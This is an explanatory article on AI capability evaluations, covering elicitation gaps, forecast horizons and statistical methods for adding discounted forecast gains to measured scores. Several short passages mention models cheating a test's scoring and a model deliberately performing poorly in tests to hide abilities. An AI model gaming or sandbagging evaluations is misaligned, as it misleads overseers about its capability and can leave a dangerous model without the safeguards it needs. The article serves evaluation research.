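# Adding forecast elicitation gains to AI evaluation results, and discounting them by how far ahead they lie

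## Measured capability, the elicitation gap and why evaluators look ahead

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators choose a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in a program or solving hard mathematics problems, let the model attempt each one several times, and report how often it succeeds. Developers evaluate their own models, and outside bodies also run evaluations, including METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Many leading developers have committed to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability, called a capability threshold, so a score that is too low can leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

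Scores are often too low. A result depends on the instructions, tools and computing budget that the testers provided, and other people may later use the same model with better ones. Evaluators therefore try to estimate how much more a model could do than it did in the test, both now and some months later, and consider that estimate alongside the measured result.

### What elicitation consists of

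Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do. A language model on its own only produces text, so to test whether it can break into a server, evaluators have to put it inside a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and manages the model's memory over a long run. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the other common techniques: prompting the model to plan or split up the task, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work.

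Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, for instance to follow instructions and use tools. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR treats basic fine-tuning of this sort as a minimum. Testers can also let the model work for longer, within a budget usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A post-training enhancement is a technique that cheaply improves a model's performance after its main training.

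Some of this work is just debugging. METR's examples include a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, and a model that submits its answer without checking it, even though most of its budget is left. The model fails the task in both cases, but the failure is little evidence of what it can do.

### Why a score is a lower bound

When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that, but they learn much less when it fails. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have got the most out of a model, so an evaluation can establish a minimum for its capability but not a maximum. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw, in the original benchmark. With a new scaffold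 from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

That is an extreme case. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more typical range. The researchers gave six models much larger token budgets than published evaluations usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
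|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the benchmark's own scale) |

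The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample held only 12 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 8 points. On HealthBench the score barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold, whereas the gains on the two software benchmarks were small because the usual budget was already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, reports a rise of about 25% on those two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. How much a test understates a model's capability therefore depends on the budget at which the testers stopped, and no standard correction would fit all five benchmarks.

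The measured gains also depend on the scoring. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with a task if any one of its submissions was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each submission was right. A hacker gets that feedback by trying out an exploit, but someone asking a medical question does not, so the gains for that user are probably smaller than the best-of-many figures suggest.

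The floor holds only if the successes are genuine, so METR's reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring, and METR warns in its guidelines about models that have memorised solutions. The floor also holds only for tasks like those in the test. METR has found that models do worse on messier work, where success is hard to score automatically.

### Three quantities

Suppose that in March a team gives a model 100 tasks and it completes 30. Its *measured capability* is 30, the score it gets with the elicitation its evaluators applied. In the same week, another team tests the same model with twenty times as many tokens and a better scaffold that anyone can download, and it completes 45. Its *reachable capability* in March is 45, the score it would get with a stated further amount of elicitation. In September a researcher publishes a new way of managing the model's memory on long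 tasks. With this method the model completes 55 tasks without retraining, so its reachable capability in September is 55.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between reachable and measured capability. Here it is 15 tasks in March and 25 tasks in September.

An evaluator working in March could measure the 45 by spending more money and effort on elicitation. The evaluator can only forecast the 55, because the method behind it does not exist yet. In practice evaluators often have to estimate both figures, since few have the resources to elicit every model as thoroughly as its most determined user will.

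The words "stated further amount" are needed because the size of the gap depends on how much extra elicitation is added. The gap at twenty times the tokens may well differ from the gap at two hundred times. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Evaluators sometimes acknowledge this dependence. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks in 2026, the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the institute wrote that it expected further gains with more tokens.

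### Why not just test again later?

People rely on a score for months after the test, and in that time methods improve and token prices fall. AISI points out that as tokens get cheaper, many more users can afford a budget that only a rich laboratory could pay for before, so a model can become more capable in ordinary users' hands even if methods stay the same.

METR's further reasons concern who will do the eliciting. If outsiders steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model), or if its developer publishes them, others can fine-tune the model in ways the evaluators never tried. The developer's own staff can do the same. Even when the weights are secure, a popular model has many users trying many prompts and tools, and a small testing team will struggle to set an upper bound on what they might find. METR also worries that a developer could adjust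 a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Serious elicitation makes that harder to get away with.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators testing for human misuse have a finite target in principle, since they only need to find whatever an attacker could find. They think current evaluations very likely miss that target, and they doubt that evaluators could match a state with money and specialists. They see no such target for a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, because the model might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out, or might deliberately do badly in the test. An allowance for better scaffolds does not cover deliberate poor performance.

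### How the deployment sets the forecast horizon

How far ahead an evaluator has to look, the *forecast horizon*, depends mostly on what the developer can still do after release.

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can test it again, block some uses, or withdraw it. The forecast therefore has to cover only the time until the next evaluation, plus the time needed to act on a bad result. A company that retests every three months and needs one month to tighten its safeguards has to look about four months ahead.

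Published weights are different because nobody can recall them. If someone finds a powerful enhancement three years later, it will work on every copy, so the forecast horizon has no end date. There is some reason to care less about distant years, because an old model matters less once better ones are freely available, but that depends on what other developers release, which the evaluators didn't measure.

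A hosted model whose weights are stolen becomes much like a published one. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models, so the four-month figure above depends on the company's security. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, so a forecast should assume the amount of elicitation that the relevant actor could manage.

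### The other "time horizon"

METR's best-known measure of AI capability, the time horizon, expresses the difficulty of the tasks a model can do as the time those tasks take a skilled human. This *task time horizon* is different from a forecast horizon, which is how far ahead an evaluator is forecasting. For example, an evaluator might forecast that the best task time horizon will rise from ten hours to thirty over a forecast horizon of six months.

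Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled human anything from 1 second to 30 hours. One of the short ones is picking out a shell script in a list of file names (3 seconds), and one of the long ones is speeding up a financial testing program with custom graphics-chip code (8 hours). They paid professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Then they ran each AI model on every task about eight times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

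$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that a human completes in time $t$. The fit estimates a horizon $h$ and a slope $\beta$ for each model. METR (2026) describes the slope as how quickly success changes with task length. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, so the model should succeed half the time on tasks of length $h$.

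For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 (both invented for this example), the curve predicts a 65% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 35% on a two-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. The predicted chance reaches 80% for tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

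A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes the tasks it completes several times faster than a person would, so the horizon does not measure how long the model works. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

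A task time horizon is a measured capability, so it also has an elicitation gap. METR uses a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, then runs the main test under a token limit. When AISI raised the token limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off attempts at the tasks that would have shown a long horizon.

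The estimates have also become very imprecise for the most capable models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) noted that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities were still getting harder to measure.

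The same multiple of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Anyone who reports an elicitation gain as "a doubling" should also give the starting horizon.

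### What an evaluator has to decide

Evaluators first have to decide how to combine an estimated gain with a measured score. They could add points, multiply a time horizon, or convert both to a common scale. They then have to decide how much less a projected gain should count when it is nine months away than when it is one month away.

The hardest decision may be when to distrust a rapid gain. Fixing a broken scaffold can raise a score a lot in a week, but it can only happen once, so extrapolating from that week would predict further gains that never arrive. Recent trends can also understate future gains. AISI had estimated, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens, that the hacking horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months. It then found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, and could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.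 When it redid the estimate for the past year's models at 50 million tokens, the trend was about 60% steeper.

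## How to combine a measurement with a forecast, and how distance in time changes the sum

Averaging a test score and a forecast is right when both estimate the same thing, such as what a model can do today. If the score measures what the model can do today and the forecast estimates how much new methods will add later, it is right to add them instead. When a model scores 40 now and is forecast to score 70 in six months, the average of 55 doesn't estimate its score at either date.

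### Averaging two estimates of the same quantity

Suppose a test puts a model's current score at 40, with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 4 points. Before the test, a colleague had predicted 46 from the model's training compute, with a standard error of 6. The usual method weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

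Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two estimates and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard errors. The test gets 69% of the weight and the prediction 31%, so the combined estimate is 41.8. Its standard error is 3.3, smaller than that of either estimate alone.

JCGM (2012), a guide from the international bodies responsible for measurement standards, describes the same step as an application of Bayes' theorem. The prior is what people believed before the measurement, and the measurement updates it. If they knew very little beforehand, the result is almost the same as the measurement.

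The formula assumes that the two errors are independent, but for forecasts they often aren't. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts of a technology's cost made by extrapolating over time with forecasts made by extrapolating over cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Averaging such forecasts reduces the error only slightly. If two forecasts each have a standard error of 6 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average has a standard error of 5.8, compared with 4.2 if the errors were independent.

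### Adding a future gain

To estimate the capability reachable $h$ months from now, the evaluator adds the measured score $m$ and the gain $g(h)$ expected from better elicitation over that period, which gives $m + g(h)$. If the errors in the two parts are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) also add, so a standard error of 4 in the measurement and 3 in the forecast give a total standard error of 5. The sum is therefore less certain than either part, whereas an average of independent estimates can be more certain than either.

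Usually the evaluator wants to know how likely the model is to pass a capability threshold $T$. To find out, take the distance from the expected capability to the threshold and divide it by the total standard error. The result is the number of standard errors by which the outcome would have to beat the forecast. If the errors follow a normal distribution, whose cumulative form is written $\Phi$, then

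$$P(\text{above } T \text{ at horizon } h) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - m - g(h)}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_g^2(h)}}\right)$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the standard error of the measurement and $\sigma_g(h)$ that of the forecast gain. The chance is 50% when the forecast lands exactly on the threshold, 16% when it falls one standard error short and 5% when it falls 1.64 short.

Engineers use the same calculation, without the forecast terms, to check manufactured goods. In one of JCGM's examples, a metal drinks container has to withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals. Its measured strength is 509.7 kilopascals with a standard error of 8.6, so it is 2.3 standard errors above the minimum and has a 99% chance of meeting the requirement.

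Extra uncertainty makes crossing the threshold more likely if the forecast is below it, because more of the distribution then lies above the threshold, and less likely if the forecast is already above it.

The normal curve is convenient but fits some scales badly. A test score can't exceed 100%, so a steady gain in points eventually becomes impossible. The logarithm of a task time horizon has no such ceiling. The curve also gives some probability to negative gains, even though an elicitation method that works in March will still be available in September.

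### How much of a recent gain is real

Evaluators often base $g(h)$ on a recent gain, but a short-run gain may be mostly noise. Suppose a model scored 35 last month and 40 this month after work on its scaffold. If each score has an independent standard error of 4, the 5-point gain has a standard error of 5.7, which is larger than the gain itself.

The remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls a noisy estimate towards what is typical:

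$$\hat{g} = \mu + \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + s^2}\,(g_{\text{obs}} - \mu)$$

In this formula, $g_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed gain, $s$ is its standard error, $\mu$ is the average gain from comparable work in the past, and $\omega$ is how much true gains vary around that average. This is precision weighting again, with the past average as the other estimate. If comparable months brought 2 points on average, and true gains varied by about 2, the evaluator should count only 11% of the difference between the observed 5 points and the average of 2, which gives an estimate of 2.3 points. If a larger test cut the error of each score to 1 point, the fraction would rise to 67% and the estimate to 4 points.

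Choosing $\mu$ and $\omega$ is the hard part. A new kind of scaffold may have no good precedents, and an evaluator who shrinks their estimate towards the gains from past minor prompt changes will miss a real jump in performance.

Still, many published gains should be shrunk heavily. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in generating text. The standard deviation of scores between runs was 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on two competition sets with 30 and 40 problems, where each problem is worth about 3 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a family of training methods, concludes that a 3-point improvement from a single run is usually noise.

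Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had trained further. The developers of one method, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. In the retest, averaged over ten seeds, the original model scored 28.7% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The three OpenRS versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, which was not significantly different. Another method, DeepScaleR, did improve on the original model, scoring 37.0% on the 2024 problems and 30.3% on the 2025 problems, compared with 28.7% and 22.3%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models also produced lasting gains.

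Some methods produced real gains on the 2024 problems, but those gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 problems because the methods had overfitted to the older set. Repeating the 2024 test would not have revealed this. An evaluator who tunes a scaffold on the test tasks runs the same risk and needs new tasks to check for overfitting.

Less noisy benchmarks help with forecasting as well as measurement. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 benchmarks and 375 models, found that predictions from scaling laws, which extrapolate from small models to large ones, had smaller errors on benchmarks where scores fluctuated less during training.

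### Picking the best of many variants

Elicitation usually means trying many prompts and scaffolds and keeping the one that scores highest. This is a sensible way to choose a scaffold, but the highest score tends to overstate what the scaffold can do, because it partly reflects luck that won't repeat.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this problem for decisions in general. When three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. This bias falls as the options become more different, because the choice then depends less on errors in the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2007) later found that an error in their simulation had made the bias fall too quickly. The corrected bias is 0.54 standard errors when the options are one standard error apart, compared with 0.22 in the original paper, and 0.07 when they are three standard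 errors apart.

The bias grows with the number of variants. If a team tests ten equally good prompts, each with an independent standard error of 4 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 6 points (1.54 standard errors) too high, which is more than the 5-point gain in the example above.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows the effect on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by letting users vote between pairs of answers. Researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a developer who published only the higher score would have been credited with an improvement. The researchers also found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models.

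The ten-prompt calculation overstates the bias if the variants are alike. Two versions of a model tend to fail the same questions, so they share much of their error, and shared error can't make one score higher than the other. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores move together.

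That correlation is easy to get wrong. In one family of fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions. It was 0.46 for the score that the leaderboard would rank, which is an equal average of two benchmarks. The smaller benchmark had under a tenth of the questions but produced 91% of the random variation in the average, and the models agreed less on it. For the team with ten prompts, a correlation of 0.90 would mean a bias of about 2 points, and 0.46 would mean about 4.5.

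Selection isn't always the main problem. Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model on a public leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to be statistically significant even assuming no selection.

The cleanest remedy is to choose the variant on one set of tasks and measure it on another. When new tasks are too expensive, shrinkage corrects for much of the bias, and Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that in tests at Meta, a recent method of this kind reduced the bias and gave more reliable error ranges.

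### What "discount" can mean

Once an evaluator has a believable recent gain, they have to decide how far ahead to extend it. People often say that distant gains should be discounted, but they use "discounted" for largely unrelated adjustments.

Sometimes they mean that *trends fade*. Easy improvements run out, so six months of work may bring less than six times last month's gain. Later results can confirm or refute this claim, and it belongs in $g(h)$.

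Sometimes they mean a *retest cut-off*, which counts only the gains that could arrive before the developer retests a hosted model and responds. For the company in the earlier example, $h$ would be four months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of one developer, which treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound and promises to watch for new techniques and reassess "as needed". That commitment is reasonable, but it gives no date, so the horizon can't be calculated from it.

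Discounting can also express *time preference*, the view that harm next year matters less than the same harm today. Measurements of AI models can't settle whether that view is justified, because the question is ethical. An evaluator who holds it should discount the harm and leave the probability alone. Suppose the chance of crossing a threshold within a year is 13%, and someone halves it because the harm is distant. Readers will take the reported 6.5% as a forecast that the model is unlikely to cross.

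### Damped trends

Forecasters in business have a standard way of making a trend fade. It goes back to the US Navy, where Gardner was worried about forecasts that overstated the demand for repair parts and left the stores with too much stock. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, modified a common method that extends the latest trend in a straight line. They multiplied the trend by a damping factor $\phi$ for each step ahead:

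$$g(h) = b\,(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h) = b\,\phi\,\frac{1-\phi^h}{1-\phi}$$

Here $b$ is the latest gain per period, and the second form holds for any $\phi$ other than 1. If $b$ is 5 points a month and $\phi$ is 0.6, the expected gain is 3 points in the next month, 1.8 in the month after, and 1.08 in the one after that. The total gain levels off at $b\phi/(1-\phi)$, or 7.5 points. Setting $\phi$ to 1 gives the straight-line forecast, and setting it to 0 gives no further gain.

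Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on 1,001 series of sales, economic and population data. They hid the last part of each series, forecast it, and compared the forecasts with the true values. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
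| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% |

The error can fall from one row to the next because only the monthly series reached 12 and 18 periods. The advantage is small one step ahead and larger further out, where straight-line forecasts tended to overshoot. The median error fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so the typical series improved less than the averages did.

These results don't support damping every trend. The method estimates $\phi$ separately for each series, and it stayed near 1 where the trend was strong. In a subset of 111 series, the fitted model damped about 20% of the yearly series but more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones, whose trends were more erratic. A rival system that damped every trend made some extremely large errors because its forecasts fell far below series that kept growing. In a later paper, *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, Gardner and McKenzie interpret $\phi$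 as a direct measure of a trend's persistence.

An evaluator with only one month's gain can't estimate persistence from it, so the factor has to be based on other evidence, such as what produced the gain. Repairing a scaffold is a one-off, which suggests a factor near 0. A factor near 1 is more plausible if the gain came from many researchers publishing new methods every month. In AISI's hacking results, newer models performed well above the earlier trend, which is a reason not to assume that AI trends fade. However, those results concern successive models, so they are weak evidence about how long one fixed model keeps improving.

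### How fast forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how large the errors in trend forecasts are at different numbers of years ahead. They collected yearly cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 that had improved significantly. They then made *hindcasts* by pretending to be in a past year, estimating the trend from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecasting the cost in each later year for which they had data. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

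Their model is a generalised Moore's law, in which the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount $\mu$ each year plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If a forecaster estimates the trend as $\hat{\mu}$ and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the error is

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + (\text{the sum of } \tau \text{ future shocks})$$

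Let $K^2$ be the variance of one year's shock. The $\tau$ future shocks are independent, so together they have a variance of $K^2\tau$. The trend estimate is an average of $m$ past changes (here $m$ counts years of data and has nothing to do with a measured score), which gives it a variance of $K^2/m$. Looking $\tau$ years ahead multiplies the mistake in the trend by $\tau$ and its variance by $\tau^2$. The total is

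$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With five years of data, the expression in brackets is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. Its two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. Beyond that, most of the variance comes from error in the estimated trend.

The hindcast errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size at every distance. Farmer and Lafond could explain the excess by assuming that shocks are correlated from year to year, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. An evaluator who treats the monthly scatter in scores as the only uncertainty could therefore be overconfident, even with the right formula. Forecasts based on longer histories had smaller errors, up to the 16 years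 the researchers could test properly.

They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and after that progress was slightly slower than forecast. Gardner and McKenzie, by contrast, found overshooting in business data, probably because the cost trends of improving technologies persist for longer than trends in monthly sales. But the choice of data also favoured persistence. The researchers dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that had not improved significantly over the whole period, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

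Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, which is discouraging for forecasts of AI, where progress has been fast. Elicitation gains also differ from these data because they arrive over months and apply to a fixed model, which may have less room to improve than a product that engineers can redesign. The $\tau + \tau^2/m$ rule is safer to apply to elicitation gains than any particular number from these data, because it follows from accumulating shocks and a limited history.

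Farmer and Lafond also used a formula with the same form as the threshold formula above to estimate when solar panels would become cheaper than an imaginary rival that started at a third of their price and didn't improve. The chance that solar was cheaper reached 50% after about 11 years whatever level of noise they assumed for the rival, because noise doesn't move the point where the two expected trends meet. But it affects the chance of an early crossing, which is what a safety evaluator worries about.

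### A worked example

A hypothetical model scores 40 against a threshold of 60. Its score rose by 5 points last month, and the measurement has a standard error of 4. Each month of forecasting adds independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the forecast's variance grows by 9 a month.

A straight-line forecast adds 30 points over six months, giving an expected score of 70. The total variance is 16 from the measurement plus 54 from the forecast, so the standard error is 8.4. This score is 1.2 standard errors above the threshold, so the chance of crossing it is 88%.

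If the gain is damped by a factor of 0.6 a month, the expected score at six months is only 47, and the chance of crossing the threshold falls to 6%. The standard error is still 8.4, because damping reduces the expected gain but not the uncertainty. By twelve months the expected score has barely risen, to 47.5, since nearly all of the expected gain came in the first few months. But the standard error has grown to 11.1, which roughly doubles the chance of crossing, to 13%.

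Most of the difference between 88% and 6% comes from a single assumption, as other damping factors show:

| Damping factor per month | Expected score at 6 months | Chance of crossing | Expected score at 12 months | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 70 | 88% | 100 | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 61 | 55% | 72 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 55 | 27% | 59 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 47 | 6% | 47 | 13% |

Few evaluators could tell from one month's data whether the right damping factor is 0.6 or 0.9. A retest cut-off makes the choice matter less. With a four-month horizon, the straight line gives a 50% chance and damping by 0.6 gives 3%. That gap is still wide, but the developer will have new data before it widens.

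The calculation also treats last month's gain as exact. Suppose instead that both monthly scores have independent errors of 4 and that the gain includes a random monthly shock of 3. The straight-line forecast multiplies the error in the gain by six, and the chance of crossing at six months falls from 88% to about 60%. With damping by 0.6, the chance rises from 6% to about 18%. More months of scores would narrow both forecasts, as would a test that repeats the same tasks, which would cancel part of the error.

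An evaluator can also use the formula to find how low a score must be to keep the chance of crossing the threshold at 5%. JCGM calls the gap between a legal limit and the strictest reading an inspector will accept a *guard band*. Here the gap must cover the expected gain plus 1.64 standard errors, an upper percentile of the kind METR used in its six-month projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With damping by 0.6, and the gain again treated as known, the gap is 21 points for a six-month horizon, so the score of 40 just fails. For twelve months it is 26 points, although the expected gain is only a third of a point larger.

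## Counting post-training gains as extra training compute

The formulas above express the forecast gain in points on one test. Such gains are hard to compare across tests, because 5 more points on general-knowledge questions may be a very different improvement from 5 more points on competition mathematics. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If an enhancement helps as much as training the model with five times the compute, its gain is 5.

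The models in the survey, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, are long out of date, so the gain sizes it reported are only of historical interest. But researchers still use the unit, and its problems remain.

### Working out one gain

Let $P_0(C)$ be the score of a model trained with compute $C$, and $P_1(C)$ its score with the enhancement. The method looks for the larger amount of compute $C'$ at which a model without the enhancement would do equally well:

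$$P_0(C') = P_1(C), \qquad \text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but searched published results for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it.

One example is verification, which OpenAI researchers tried on school mathematics problems in 2021. They had GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 practice problems, then fine-tuned a copy of it, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. In the test, the model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did better this way than a version with 175 billion that answered directly after ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 26 times the compute. Because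 the smaller one still did better, verification was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

At about 200 tokens per solution, the verifier's training text came to 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion used to train GPT-3. Running the system takes about 200 times as much compute as generating a single answer, because it has to write 100 solutions and then rate them.

Sometimes no suitable pair of models exists, and the compute equivalent of a gain has to be estimated from a fitted curve. A later verification method, which checked each step of the reasoning, scored about 8 points higher than the older one. On the same test, 200 times more training compute had added 20 points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to $200^{8/20}$, or about 8 times the compute.

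### Sizes and costs in 2023

The survey sorted enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (picking one of many candidate answers) and data (producing better material for fine-tuning). The types overlap because many scaffolds also generate several candidate answers.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple) |
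|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: calculator, search engine, translator and others | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: reasoning step by step | over 9 on several benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS: searching a tree of possible actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Solution choice | Verification | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
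| Data | Orca: imitating a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. One web-browsing enhancement needed only 0.01%, which would be $5,000. Far more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train a leading model.

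They concluded that developers should keep a *safety buffer* by introducing protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous. A developer could count a task as passed at a low success rate, or require fewer passes before acting. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half of the tasks. They thought a smaller buffer could be enough if the developer monitored how customers used the model and could block risky enhancements. They didn't say how large the buffer should be. That depends on how fast gains accumulate, which the survey left to future work.

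### From a list of gains to a yearly rate

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate that rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They were mainly interested in published or stolen models.

They dated each enhancement, from few-shot prompting (putting solved examples in the prompt) in May 2020 to LATS in October 2023. Then they reduced each published gain to a guess for an "average task". For example, they estimated that a web-browsing tool had a gain of 20 for answering questions, but counted it as 8 because it helps less with other work. They also guessed how well each enhancement would combine with earlier ones of the same type. Few-shot prompting had a gain of 26, and chain of thought had a gain of 3 on its own. Because they expected the two to overlap, they multiplied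 26 by the square root of 3, which gave a total of 45 for prompting.

To combine the five types, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

$$\text{total gain} = G_0 \times G_1^{M} \times G_2^{M^2} \times G_3^{M^3} \times G_4^{M^4}$$

$M$ is a constant between 0 (only the best type counts) and 1 (all the gains multiply), and is set to 0.6. By late 2023 the totals for each type were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into an overall gain of about 45,000. With $M$ at 0.3 it would be about 1,200, and plain multiplication would give 860 million.

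The yearly rate is less sensitive than the total, but it still varies a lot:

| Constant $M$ | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 4 times |
| 0.45 | about 6 times |
| 0.6 (their choice) | about 10 times |
| 0.8 | about 40 times |

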